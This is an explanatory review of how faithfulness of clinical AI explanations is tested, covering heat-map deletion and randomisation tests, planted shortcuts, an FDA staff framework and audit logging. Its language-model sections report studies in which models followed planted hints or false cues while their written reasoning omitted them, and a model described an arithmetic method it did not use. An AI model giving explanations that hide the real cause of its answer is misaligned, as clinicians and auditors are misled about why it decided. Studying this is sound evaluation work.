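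The last column also shows why attribution methods disagree. Lactate's importance to the new model is 0, 18.3, 27.5 or 55 points, and each figure is the correct answer to a different question. A test can pick the right figure only after someone has decided which question the reader is asking.

Heat maps also differ between methods. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout both scored 0.336 in the MRI study, but Poolpol and colleagues found that they produced noticeably different maps of scans without a lesion. A clinician who saw both maps could not use the scores to choose between them.

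Deleting inputs cumulatively solves part of the redundancy problem. If an explanation ranks lactate and blood pressure first and second, the output falls to 5% at the second deletion. However, an explanation that lists only lactate would fail the deletion test, although it would pass an insertion test because high lactate was enough to produce the 60%. Both tests are therefore worth running, since an input that does well on insertion but badly on deletion probably has a substitute in the record.

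A tester could also delete every possible combination of inputs. The Sepsis ImmunoScore has 22 inputs, which give about 4.2 million combinations, and a computer could run all of them for a single patient. A heat map of 14 by 14 cells gives about 10⁵⁹ combinations, which is too many to run.

With real models, it is hard to tell redundancy from a bad explanation. *Are Compact Rationales Free?* (2026) reports deletion tests on lung cancer slides, which software divides into small tiles. When the researchers deleted the 256 tiles that a model called TransMIL ranked highest, the probability of the correct class fell by only 0.001. Redundancy might explain this, since a tumour can cover many tiles. But a different ranking method for TransMIL produced a drop of 0.046, so the original ranking was probably at least part of the problem. The researchers say that when deletion raises the probability,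 the usual cause is noisy ranking or saturation, meaning an output so close to its maximum that losing some evidence hardly lowers it.

*GRAPE* (2026) reports a more extreme case, from 200 chest X-rays of patients with active tuberculosis. As a program replaced the highlighted pixels with the average colour value, two networks stayed confident throughout, with average confidence above 0.92. To reach that average, even a network that started at 100% confidence and then dropped straight to zero would have had to stay at 100% until 92% of the pixels were gone. The paper attributes this to the networks relying on texture spread over the whole image. The networks may instead classify a blank image as tuberculosis, in which case the test is weak evidence about the heat maps. Running them on a blank image would help to show which explanation is right.

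### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that replaces a network's weights with random numbers and keeps the image the same. The weights contain everything the network learned in training, so if the heat map doesn't change, it can't depend on what the network learned.

The researchers randomised the network's layers one after another, starting at the output, and measured how similar each new map was to the original. They used everyday photographs and other standard image collections, not medical scans. The maps from Grad-CAM and the plain gradient changed. Guided Backprop, which traces the gradient back through the network and discards negative values, produced nearly the same maps however much of the network was random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backprop with Grad-CAM. Both methods' maps looked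 very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture and involves no training.

In another version of the test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. If a heat map of a CT scan looks the same whether the network learned real diagnoses or shuffled ones, the map explains nothing about how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

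Looking at the maps was a poor way to judge the results. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, although the ranking of the pixels, with positive and negative contributions counted separately, no longer correlated with the original.

The test became popular, but later work found serious faults in it. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proved that maps of random noise get close to the best possible score, because two sets of noise never resemble each other. The test therefore favours noisy methods, such as plain gradients.

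They also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its pattern when the upper layers are randomised, because the lower layers still work as before. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can use it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that carry signals past a layer unchanged, so randomising that layer only partly alters the output.

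Binder and colleagues then ran a deletion test in which they blurred patches of each image. Guided Backprop, which had done badly under randomisation, clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. The two tests thus gave conflicting results about which methods are faithful. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the randomisation test also depends on the task. On images of two objects, only one of which determined the label, the plain gradient and Guided Backprop both passed.

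Noise can pass the randomisation test, so a pass is weak evidence of fidelity. A failure is more informative, but it is a better reason to run other tests than to discard the method.

### Planting a shortcut

Researchers don't know the correct explanation for an ordinary model's predictions, but they can test explanations on a model built to rely mainly on a known feature. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) pasted a hospital's tag onto every pre-puberty image in a set of hand X-rays, then trained a network to sort the X-rays by bone age. To check that the network relied on the tag, they added it to images that the network had placed in other classes. They counted a network as relying on the tag if more than 85% of these images switched to pre-puberty, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

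They repeated this with a striped pattern and with a blurred background, and also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Then they compared the heat maps in three situations:

- The network uses the shortcut, and the image contains it. Here the maps revealed the tag and the stripes, but did less well with the blur.
- The network uses the shortcut, but the image doesn't contain it. This is the position of an auditor who has no idea what to look for and inspects ordinary X-rays. None of the methods could reliably distinguish this network from a normal one.
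- The network is normal, but the image contains the tag. Some maps wrongly indicated that the network relied on it.

The failure on ordinary X-rays is partly unavoidable, because an image without a tag has no tag for the map to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing images that contain the suspected shortcut and drawing the map for the diagnosis that the shortcut favours, which requires an auditor to suspect a particular shortcut first. Blur is also difficult to detect, because red across the background doesn't show that the model used the background's sharpness as evidence.

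Because of the false alarms, a red patch over a side marker suggests that a network relies on the marker but does not prove it. DeGrave and colleagues got much stronger evidence about their COVID-19 networks by swapping the markers and watching the predictions change.

The 2022 experiments also included 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They saw outputs from a dog-breed classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend it. When participants had not been warned about possible shortcuts, no explanation method helped them notice that the classifier relied on one. Among those who had been warned, only concept activation helped, and only with visible shortcuts. This method measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the user supplies, such as stripes.

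*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that some explanations may be effective at revealing a shortcut nobody has named in advance. It presents a way to score any type of explanation on how well it does this. The two conclusions are compatible if the explanations contain traces of the shortcut that a statistical comparison can detect but a person can't.

A newer method automates the comparison. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides every image into regions and ranks the regions by their average importance across a whole dataset. It repeats the ranking for three models: the model under test, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict a sensitive attribute, such as the patient's sex. A region that ranks high for the model under test and the attribute model but low for the balanced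 model is a candidate shortcut. This can reveal shortcuts that nobody would notice by eye. The auditor still needs a record of the attribute, so the method would probably miss a shortcut linked to an unrecorded one.

### Overlap with radiologists' markings

The most intuitive test of a heat map is to ask a radiologist to outline the disease and see whether the map highlights the same place. A common measure is intersection over union, the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. If the outline and the highlighted region each cover 100 pixels and share 50, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. A simpler test checks only whether the map's brightest point falls inside the outline.

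Saporta and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven heat map methods with radiologists' outlines. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven were significantly worse than a human benchmark, which came from radiologists marking the same images. Overlap with the outlines measures a heat map's plausibility, because the outlines show where the disease is, not what the network used. The maps may misrepresent what the networks used, but this comparison can't establish that.

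A low score can mean that the map is wrong about a sound network, or that it correctly shows a network relying on the side marker. The network may also be using tissue around the lesion, which radiologists look at too but don't include in the outline. A high score is also ambiguous, because an edge detector, which has no connection to the network, could score high by highlighting a tumour's sharp border.

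The breast MRI study provides direct evidence that similarly plausible heat maps can differ in fidelity. On malignant scans, most of the maps for a particular diagnosis highlighted the lesion, so a radiologist might have judged them about equally good. Yet their average scores in the deletion test ranged from 0.336 to 0.447, compared with 0.512 for random order. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that one cannot assess a heat map's quality by judging its clinical plausibility.

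Overlap can measure fidelity if the tester already knows what the network uses. If the network relies only on a tag planted in the images, for example, an accurate map highlights only the tag. The tester can use the same overlap formula, but compare the map with the tag's known position instead of a radiologist's outline.

### The FDA staff framework

Lago and colleagues combine several of these tests in their framework for medical imaging. They work in the FDA's device research laboratories, but their article is research and not a rule. It carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the agency's policy, and manufacturers have no duty to follow it. The framework has four criteria:

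| Criterion | What the tester measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the explanation stays similar when the image changes slightly |
| Plausibility | Whether it matches experts' markings or another accepted reference |
| Fidelity | Whether it reflects the mechanisms the model used |
| Usefulness | Whether it helps medical professionals perform a task |

They illustrate the first three with 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contain one lesion. Because software generated the images, the researchers knew where each lesion was and could vary the X-ray dose without exposing anyone to radiation. They trained a network to find lesions with a 7 mm radius in fatty breast tissue, where it reached a perfect AUC of 1. They then made the task harder by testing it on lesions with a 5 mm radius.

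They compared two ways of drawing heat maps. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network one after another and records how much the output falls. Eigen CAM extracts the main pattern in the network's internal feature maps. The results were as follows:

- On consistency, the maps fluctuated notably when the researchers changed the dose or rotated the image by up to 50 degrees, although the network's accuracy stayed stable.
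- On plausibility, Ablation CAM's maps overlapped the lesions significantly better than Eigen CAM's.
- On fidelity, covering the region that Ablation CAM highlighted reduced the network's accuracy, while covering Eigen CAM's region did not.

The fidelity result is reasonable evidence for Ablation CAM. It is also unsurprising, because a method that works by switching off parts of the network has an advantage in a test based on removal. Lago and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy can fall for reasons other than a change in how the network makes its predictions.

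One of their examples is less convincing. They covered the most highlighted region of an image, and the network's prediction stayed the same while the heat map changed a lot. They read this as a sign of higher fidelity. But the map had to change because its brightest region was covered. The unchanged prediction suggests that the region mattered little or that the network could rely on other parts of the image instead.

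Consistency is also a limited test of fidelity. An edge detector would score well on it, because the edges in an image barely move when the dose changes slightly. And if a network uses different evidence when the image is rotated, a faithful map should change too. The network could be switching evidence this way even if its accuracy is stable across 150 images.

The order of the criteria also serves as a filter. In a 2025 preprint, Lago and colleagues wrote that explanations with low scores on the first three "need not proceed" to studies with people. The journal version keeps this filter in different wording. The framework sets no pass marks, so developers have to choose and justify their own.

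The difficulty is that a low plausibility score can come from two situations that call for opposite responses:

| | High fidelity | Low fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| **High plausibility** | Go on to a study with clinicians | Reject the method, which would mislead its readers |
| **Low plausibility** | Keep the method and investigate the model | Reject the method |

A heat map may correctly show that a network relies on patient information printed in the background of an image. A developer who drops the method because this map looks implausible loses the tool that found the network's fault. The next method may pass because it highlights lesions, even though the network ignores them. An implausible but faithful map could also point to a sign of disease that radiologists don't usually mark.

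Lago and colleagues defend their order by arguing that an implausible explanation may give clinicians no meaningful insight, however well it matches the model's mechanisms. This argument has some merit if other tests have already shown that the model is sound, because an odd map then probably reflects a poor explanation method. But one of the main reasons for wanting an explanation is to find out whether the model is sound. Lago and colleagues also say that testers should evaluate plausibility and fidelity independently, which is hard to reconcile with a sequence in which failing one test can rule out the other.

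Testing plausibility first also doesn't save money. Plausibility and fidelity can both be tested on existing images, but a plausibility test usually needs experts to mark the disease on them, while a deletion test needs only the images and the model. The synthetic mammograms couldn't have exposed the problem, because the lesion was the only intended difference between positive and negative images. The network had little opportunity to learn a shortcut, so the more faithful method was likely to also be the more plausible one.

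Testing fidelity first would also keep implausible but faithful maps available for studies with clinicians. These maps are among the most valuable to show clinicians if the developer can't fix the model or the hospital is already using it. Only a study with radiologists can show whether such a map is useful, that is, whether they notice red over the printed text and reject the output.

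## Tests of written explanations from language models

Grad-CAM calculates a heat map from a network's internal values, so the map has at least some connection to the model. A written explanation may have none. The sentence "High lactate and rapid breathing are the main reasons for this patient's raised risk" could come from a language model in three ways:

- In self-explanation, the language model estimates the risk itself and gives its own reasons. The sentence has fidelity if lactate and breathing rate did most to determine the estimate.
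- In narration, another model produces the 60%, a method such as SHAP produces the table of contributions, and the language model puts the table into words. The sentence can be true to the table, but it is true to the model only if the table is too.
- In outside justification, the language model receives the patient's record and a classifier's output, but no information about how the classifier works. It can't know whether the classifier used lactate or the hour of the blood test, so it can only be right by luck.

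Most research concerns self-explanation, particularly chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many language models write before they answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that for reasoning to be faithful, each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, and the steps must include every critical cause, though they need not describe every internal computation. They also ask for sound reasoning, but concede that this is not strictly necessary, since a model can accurately report bad reasoning. They examined 35 medical papers on chain of thought and found that 14 relied on it as an account of the model's internal computation.

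### Deleting the evidence that an explanation cites

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran an ablation test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. They used 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a dataset in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave an answer and up to five steps of reasoning, and each step had to quote the words in the question that supported it. The researchers then replaced one quoted passage at a time in the question with "REDACTED" and asked the question again.

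The answer changed only about 10% of the time. Most of the cited passages were therefore not individually necessary for the answer, but the models may still have used them, since an exam question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis.

The researchers draw a stronger conclusion from the direction of the changes. Their damage rate is the share of deletions that turned a right answer wrong, and their rescue rate is the share that turned a wrong answer right. Damage minus rescue gives the net flip, and they read a negative value as likely evidence of unfaithful reasoning:

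| Model | Questions right at first | Questions wrong at first | Net flip (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92 | 8 | −0.28 (−0.54 to −0.02) |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86 | 14 | −0.04 (−0.16 to 0.09) |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 89 | 11 | −0.16 (−0.40 to 0.07) |

This evidence is weak. Each rescue rate is based on 8 to 14 wrong answers, and two of the three intervals include zero. Accuracy fell slightly for all three models, although the researchers write that deletions improved predictions more often than they harmed them. The two rates they compare have very different denominators. For ChatGPT-5, the published figures imply that deletions spoiled about 5% of the 92 right answers and rescued about a third of the 8 wrong ones, or roughly five answers lost for every three gained.

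A model may also correct a wrong answer just by trying again. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines problems that seemed to show the effect of a hint, because a Llama model had failed them without one. The model solved 59% of them when it tried again without the hint. Some of the rescues on MedQA could also be due to chance on a second attempt.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test on six models and 150 MedQA questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed the explicit mentions of one concept at a time. On average, the answer changed for 23.3% of the concepts removed.

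Their worked example is a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart, whose mother took lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o-mini attributed the case to DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and chose low parathyroid hormone as the likely finding. It cited five concepts:

| Cited concept | Answer after removal | Classification |
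|---|---|---|
| Unusual physical features | Same | Unused |
| Heart anomalies | Different | Causal |
| Mother's substance use | Same | Unused |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Different | Causal |
| Underactive parathyroid glands | Different | Causal |

The explanation scores 3 out of 5. But DiGeorge syndrome and underactive parathyroid glands are the model's conclusions and do not appear in the case as printed in the paper. Trying to remove them leaves the case unchanged, so the new answers may have been due to chance. The same model also changed its answer on one of three paraphrases of this question.

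### Subtracting the baseline flip rate

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Rewording a question without changing its meaning can also change the answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 MedQA cases, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1% of the answers. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the 14.9% rate does not show that the model is sensitive to gender.

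Bolla and colleagues don't subtract a baseline, but their data allow two estimates of one. They asked every question ten times and recorded how often each model gave the same answer. If a model gives its usual answer in 92% of runs, two runs will disagree between 8% and about 15% of the time, depending on how the other answers are distributed. The third column below applies this calculation to each model. The researchers also measured how often answers changed after a paraphrase:

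| Model | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Two runs of the same question disagree | Answer changed after a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 8–15% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 17–30% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 33% | 8–15% | 14% |
| MiniMax | 13% | 9–17% | 14% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 4–8% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 27–45% | 51% |

Removing a cited concept has a clearly larger effect than either baseline for MedGemma and the distilled DeepSeek-R1. For GLM-4.7, MiniMax and OpenBioLLM, it may have no effect beyond the baselines. The second column averages 25%, slightly above the headline 23.3%, and the paraphrase column averages 22.5%.

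Subtracting the paraphrase rate probably removes too much, because a paraphrase rewrites the whole question, while removing a concept may change only a few words. Yang and colleagues recommend harmless edits that change about as many words as the edit under test. The rerun estimate would also be too high if the removal test used less random settings than the ten repeated runs. Even so, the share of concepts that were individually necessary is probably well below 23.3%. The share that the models used could be higher, because removing a concept may not change the answer when other evidence supports the same answer.

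### Why correct answers scored lower

Bolla and colleagues' most surprising result is that explanations of correct answers scored lower (0.212) than explanations of incorrect ones (0.398). They suggest that a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut and then rationalise it in plausible clinical language. Two mundane explanations fit the data at least as well.

MiniMax scored 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones. The researchers classed 102 of the 150 questions as easy because most of the models answered them correctly, so correct answers were bound to be concentrated there. One possible explanation for the gap in scores is that easy questions probably contain more redundant evidence, so removing a single concept is less likely to change the answer. Removing all the cited concepts together would help distinguish redundancy from a shortcut, and the researchers list this as future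 work.

The other is that models are less consistent on questions they get wrong. Suppose a model gives its usual answer in 95% of runs on the questions it gets right and in 80% on those it gets wrong, with all its other runs going to one alternative. Two runs of an unchanged question would then disagree 9.5% of the time in the first group and 32% in the second:

| | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
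|---|---|---|
| Answer changed after removing a concept | 21.2% | 39.8% |
| Hypothetical baseline flip rate | 9.5% | 32.0% |
| Difference | 11.7 points | 7.8 points |

After subtraction, the correct answers score higher. The two consistency figures are invented, but in the real data the score was also higher on questions where the model was less consistent. This held for all six models, with an overall correlation of −0.466. Bolla and colleagues take this to mean that a consistent model may have a stable shortcut. But a model that changed its answers at random would produce the same correlation, whatever its explanations contained. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that correct answers come with less faithful explanations.

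### Planting a hint

Hint tests are more convincing because the researcher supplies the cause, as Adebayo and colleagues did when they added a hospital tag to X-rays. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question stating that a particular option was correct. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 chose the suggested option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points, too much to be due to chance.

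Explanations from ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude's mentioned it in 51% of cases. The researchers searched for set phrases, so they may have missed some subtle mentions. The models may have followed the hint because developers train them to accept what users tell them. But if the hint determined the choice, an explanation that gives only medical reasons leaves out the main cause.

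Omitting a cue from an explanation is informative only if the cue affected the model's answer. In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues showed the models three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B. No explanation mentioned this pattern, but the models wrongly picked B in only 1% to 2% of cases, so there was little influence to report.

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, ran a much larger test that included a newer commercial model, GPT-5.4. They added one of two false cues to 8,627 questions. One was a fabricated medical claim that supported a wrong option, and the other was a bare assertion that the option was correct. On a subset of 1,153 questions, they also checked whether the response mentioned the cue:

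| | R1-14B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option after a false medical claim | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Chose the wrong option after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Response did not mention the false claim | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Response did not mention the bare assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |

The bare assertion had more influence than the false claim, and the responses mentioned the assertion less often. It increased how often GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option by 71 percentage points when it seemed to come from an authority, but by only 4 points when it seemed to come from the patient.

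An explanation can leave out a claim and still be faithful if the claim didn't influence the answer. When GPT-5.4's response didn't mention the false medical claim, the model had usually rejected it, choosing the suggested option in only 2% of cases. When the response didn't mention the bare assertion, the model had chosen the suggested option in 61% of cases.

The models' chains of thought, also called reasoning traces, omitted the cue much less often, in only 2% to 19% of cases. Linzmayer and Elhadad also asked another language model to detect answers that a cue had corrupted. With false alarms allowed on 5% of sound answers, it caught 78% of the corrupted ones when it had an open model's trace and guidance on what to look for, but at most 32% from any response alone. The providers of the leading commercial models withhold the full trace, so a hospital's auditor may have only the response.

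### Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions. They changed a clinically meaningful detail, such as the patient's age or the severity of a condition, and checked whether the reasoning changed too. In one example, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", but Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute illness and recommended the same drug.

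Across the 11 models with reasoning available to examine, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the reasoning nor the answer. The reasoning mentioned the new detail in only 10.5% of cases. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually reasonable. A faithful explanation also need not mention a detail, such as the patient's age, that made no difference to the model's answer. The mountain sickness example is a clear error, but the 72.9% also includes harmless omissions.

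Xu and colleagues also ran more direct tests, in which they shortened, reordered or altered the written reasoning and had each model continue from the damaged version. The median change in accuracy was about zero. Asking nine open models for the answer with no written reasoning also made little difference, with a median gap of 0.4 percentage points. Xu and colleagues call this reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't cause the answer. They reserve "unfaithful" for reasoning that also misdescribes how the answer arose.

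However, the models still had the whole question, so they could have ignored the damaged text and solved the problem again. Most of the models were also small, and many exam questions require only recall. Barez and colleagues note that on harder problems, a model may need the intermediate results in its written reasoning to reach an answer. A model that does not rely on its written reasoning for a question about mountain sickness may therefore still rely on it for a patient with a long and contradictory record.

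Linzmayer and Elhadad found that written reasoning can carry the influence of a cue that it never mentions. They took 40 reasoning traces in which R1-14B had reached the answer that the cue suggested without mentioning the cue. They cut each trace at successive points, attached the beginning to the same question without the cue, and had the model finish it 30 times. Since the cue was gone, any shift towards the suggested answer had to come from the reasoning text.

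The probability of the planted answer typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the trace when the cue was a false medical claim, and about 72% of the way through when it was a bare assertion. The reasoning in these traces affected the answer, although it concealed the original cause. The researchers chose cases where the cue had a clear effect, so the result doesn't show how common such reasoning is. They also didn't compare these traces with ordinary ones, where the answer may also become likely only late. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), on medical models that read images, raises another problem with such experiments, which is that a model may follow edited reasoning merely because it tends to follow the text it is given.

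### Looking inside the network

All these tests compare inputs with outputs, but researchers with access to the network can also examine its internal values. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined a rough estimate of the sum with features that worked like a lookup table. When asked for its method, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Its answer was correct, but its explanation, though plausible, did not describe how the network had added the numbers.

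Researchers commonly use activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a network into another to see whether the output changes. If they copied the values associated with a high lactate into a run with a normal lactate and the predicted risk rose, those values would be part of the cause of the prediction. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) uses patching to find where biomedical language models encode knowledge about groups of drugs. This is a step towards checking medical explanations, but knowing where a model stores a fact doesn't show whether it used that fact for a particular patient.

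*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) applies activation patching to written reasoning. It cautions that the interpretation depends heavily on how researchers measure the change in output. Barez and colleagues add that detailed methods scale poorly to large models, and that altering internal values can have unintended effects. For now, internal checks are better suited to research than to routine hospital use.

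Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, call fidelity the weakest part of current evaluation. They found only one clinical study that tested it by ablation. Their search was not exhaustive, and the work on MedQA includes more such studies. But those studies also use multiple-choice questions, which are a poor substitute for a patient record built up over several years.

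### Checking a narrated attribution claim by claim

Narration is easier to test because the table of contributions provides something to check each claim against. The two sentences about the woman with suspected sepsis contain these claims:

| Claim in the text | Entry in the table | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High lactate raised the risk | +12 | Correct |
| Rapid breathing raised the risk | +8 | Correct |
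| These were the two main reasons | The two largest contributions | Correct |
| Low blood pressure also suggested a problem | +6 | Correct |
| An infection is impairing her circulation | None | Unsupported |

In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) automated this kind of check. The study's model predicts whether a person with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. Four language models turned its Shapley values into 51,200 reports for doctors. A program then split each report into claims and compared them with the Shapley values.

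The first checker, which was rule-based, flagged none of the errors in 50 reports that a physician reviewed. Of those reports, 27 had at least one claim that reversed the direction of an effect or misstated a fact about the patient. The checker often missed the claims themselves, because a report can list several findings under a heading such as "factors lowering the risk" without repeating the direction for each one. In a larger sample, it found 120 claims about direction or ranking, while a language model acting as a judge found 8,615 about direction alone.

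Kamalov therefore used the judge to measure accuracy. When the narrators filled in a fixed template, 74% of the direction claims from the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, agreed with the table, compared with 92% for Qwen2.5-14B and 100% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Across all the prompts, Sonnet made two errors in 4,228 direction claims. The judge agreed well with the reviewed reports, but this check was not fully independent because a language model had drafted the reviews and a single physician had confirmed them.

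Capable models can thus describe a table in words almost perfectly, but even a perfect description repeats the table's faults, such as the identical Shapley values of the two-input sepsis models.

In the dementia study, the software had to substitute something for missing test results, because many patients never have an expensive brain scan or a spinal fluid test. Depending on the method, it assigned 12% to 23% of the total attribution to tests that nobody had performed. A report that cites such a test matches the table but misleads the doctor about the patient. When the prompt named the missing tests, the three smaller narrators mentioned that a test was missing 88% of the time, up from 48%, and cited missing tests as evidence about 20 times less often. However, they sometimes said a test was missing when the patient had had it. A template with a field for missing tests, which could contain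 "none", eliminated this error.

### Justifying a classifier from outside

A language model given only a classifier's output can still write a convincing justification. The closest evidence in the dementia study comes from claims about whether a missing test result would change the prediction. The narrator's input did not include this information. Kamalov had the real results and could check each claim by restoring the missing result and seeing whether the predicted risk changed by at least 10 percentage points.

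The three smaller narrators were right 27% to 41% of the time, depending on the prompt. With free-form prompts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right 17% of the time or less, though it described the contributions in the table almost perfectly. The template raised its accuracy to 82%, but a narrator that always wrote "this test would not change the result" would have been right about 83% of the time, because only about 17% of the restored tests Claude Sonnet 5.5 discussed changed the prediction.

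Accuracy rose to 99.9% when a program compared Sonnet's claims with the restored results and returned the wrong claims for correction. The smaller narrators reached only 69% with the same help. The corrections gave the narrators information about the classifier that they could not have worked out from the patient's record.

A hospital could apply the same principle to the sepsis model. Before the doctor sees "high lactate is the main reason", software could run ablation tests on lactate and the other inputs, and withhold the sentence if another input mattered much more.

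## What audits of clinical models have found

Eight months after the woman with suspected sepsis left hospital, an auditor can study the model's 60% only if the hospital kept enough to reconstruct it. Quite apart from any legal duty to keep logs, the auditor needs six things:

| Item | For the invented patient | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version running that night | A retrained model may give a different output |
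| Inputs | Lactate of 3.8, with the time of the sample | The record may since have gained later or corrected results |
| Preprocessing | How the software converted units and filled gaps | The model may have received a value that nobody measured |
| Output | 60% | A rerun should match it |
| Explanation method and settings | SHAP, with its comparison patients, number of samples and random seed | Other settings give other contributions |
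| What the doctor saw | The full table, or only "60%" | She can't have relied on something that was not on her screen |

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a standard record with nine fields for each use of a model: a header, the model, the user, the patient, the inputs, internal artifacts, the outputs shown to people, outcomes and feedback. Attribution maps belong with the optional internal artifacts, while any explanation the clinician saw belongs with the outputs. This separation is useful because software may compute a full attribution table but show the doctor only one sentence. MedLog has no dedicated field for preprocessing or for the explanation's settings, so a hospital would have to make sure its records include them.

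A hospital has to save a language model's output itself because a rerun may not reproduce it. At the University of California San Diego, a language model answered questions about patients' records for a report on sepsis care. Noori and colleagues found that repeated answers to the same question about the same patient agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but only 88.4% when the question was whether the patient had severe sepsis.

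### Explanations that change between runs

LIME and many versions of SHAP rely on random samples, so they can give different explanations of the same output. In the first two-input sepsis model, for example, lactate's Shapley value is 27.5 points, the average of 5 and 50. A program that estimated this value from ten randomly chosen orderings would typically be off by about 7 points, so it might report 23 points in one run and 32 in the next. With 1,000 orderings, the typical error would fall to 0.7 points. Sampling is unnecessary with two inputs, but a model with 22 inputs has far too many orderings to try them all.

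Suppose the doctor's table ranked lactate first, but the auditor's rerun ranks breathing rate first. The auditor can't tell whether someone changed the model, someone corrected the record, or the sampling came out differently. Saving the random seed lets the rerun reproduce the original sampling, but that sample is still arbitrary. The auditor should also try several other seeds and ignore any difference between inputs that does not appear consistently across them.

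An output should be explained using the version of the model that produced it, because a hospital might have retrained the model in the meantime, for example to make its error rates more equal between racial groups. In *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Anderson and Visweswaran (2025) retrained models that predict urinary infections in young children for this purpose. The SHAP rankings before and after retraining had a correlation of 0.96 for logistic regression but only 0.61 for a neural network. The network is an extreme case, because after retraining it detected only about 1% of the infections. The ranking can also shift more for one group than for another. For a random forest that still worked after retraining, the correlation was 0.96 for Black patients and 0.86 for the others.

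### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US project from the 1990s that tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. But a program that learned readable rules from the same kind of data produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, and the researchers reasoned that the networks must have learned it too. They knew how to correct the networks for asthma, but worried about other patterns of this kind that they had no way to find, so they chose logistic regression instead.

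Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, and built an additive model of the same form as the explainable boosting machine. The model has 46 terms for single inputs and 10 for pairs. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, as did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Researchers on the original project had not noticed these last two effects.

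Patients with asthma who developed pneumonia really were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked so well. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied them the treatment that made their risk low.

The rule learner and the 1990s logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, so it was in the data and not a quirk of one method. Inspecting the model cannot explain the pattern, because the asthma term shows only that predicted risk falls. The explanation comes from knowledge of how hospitals treated these patients. Caruana and colleagues only suspect a similar cause for chronic lung disease and chest pain, and they call for further investigation. An auditor could start by comparing how often patients with and without each condition went to intensive care.

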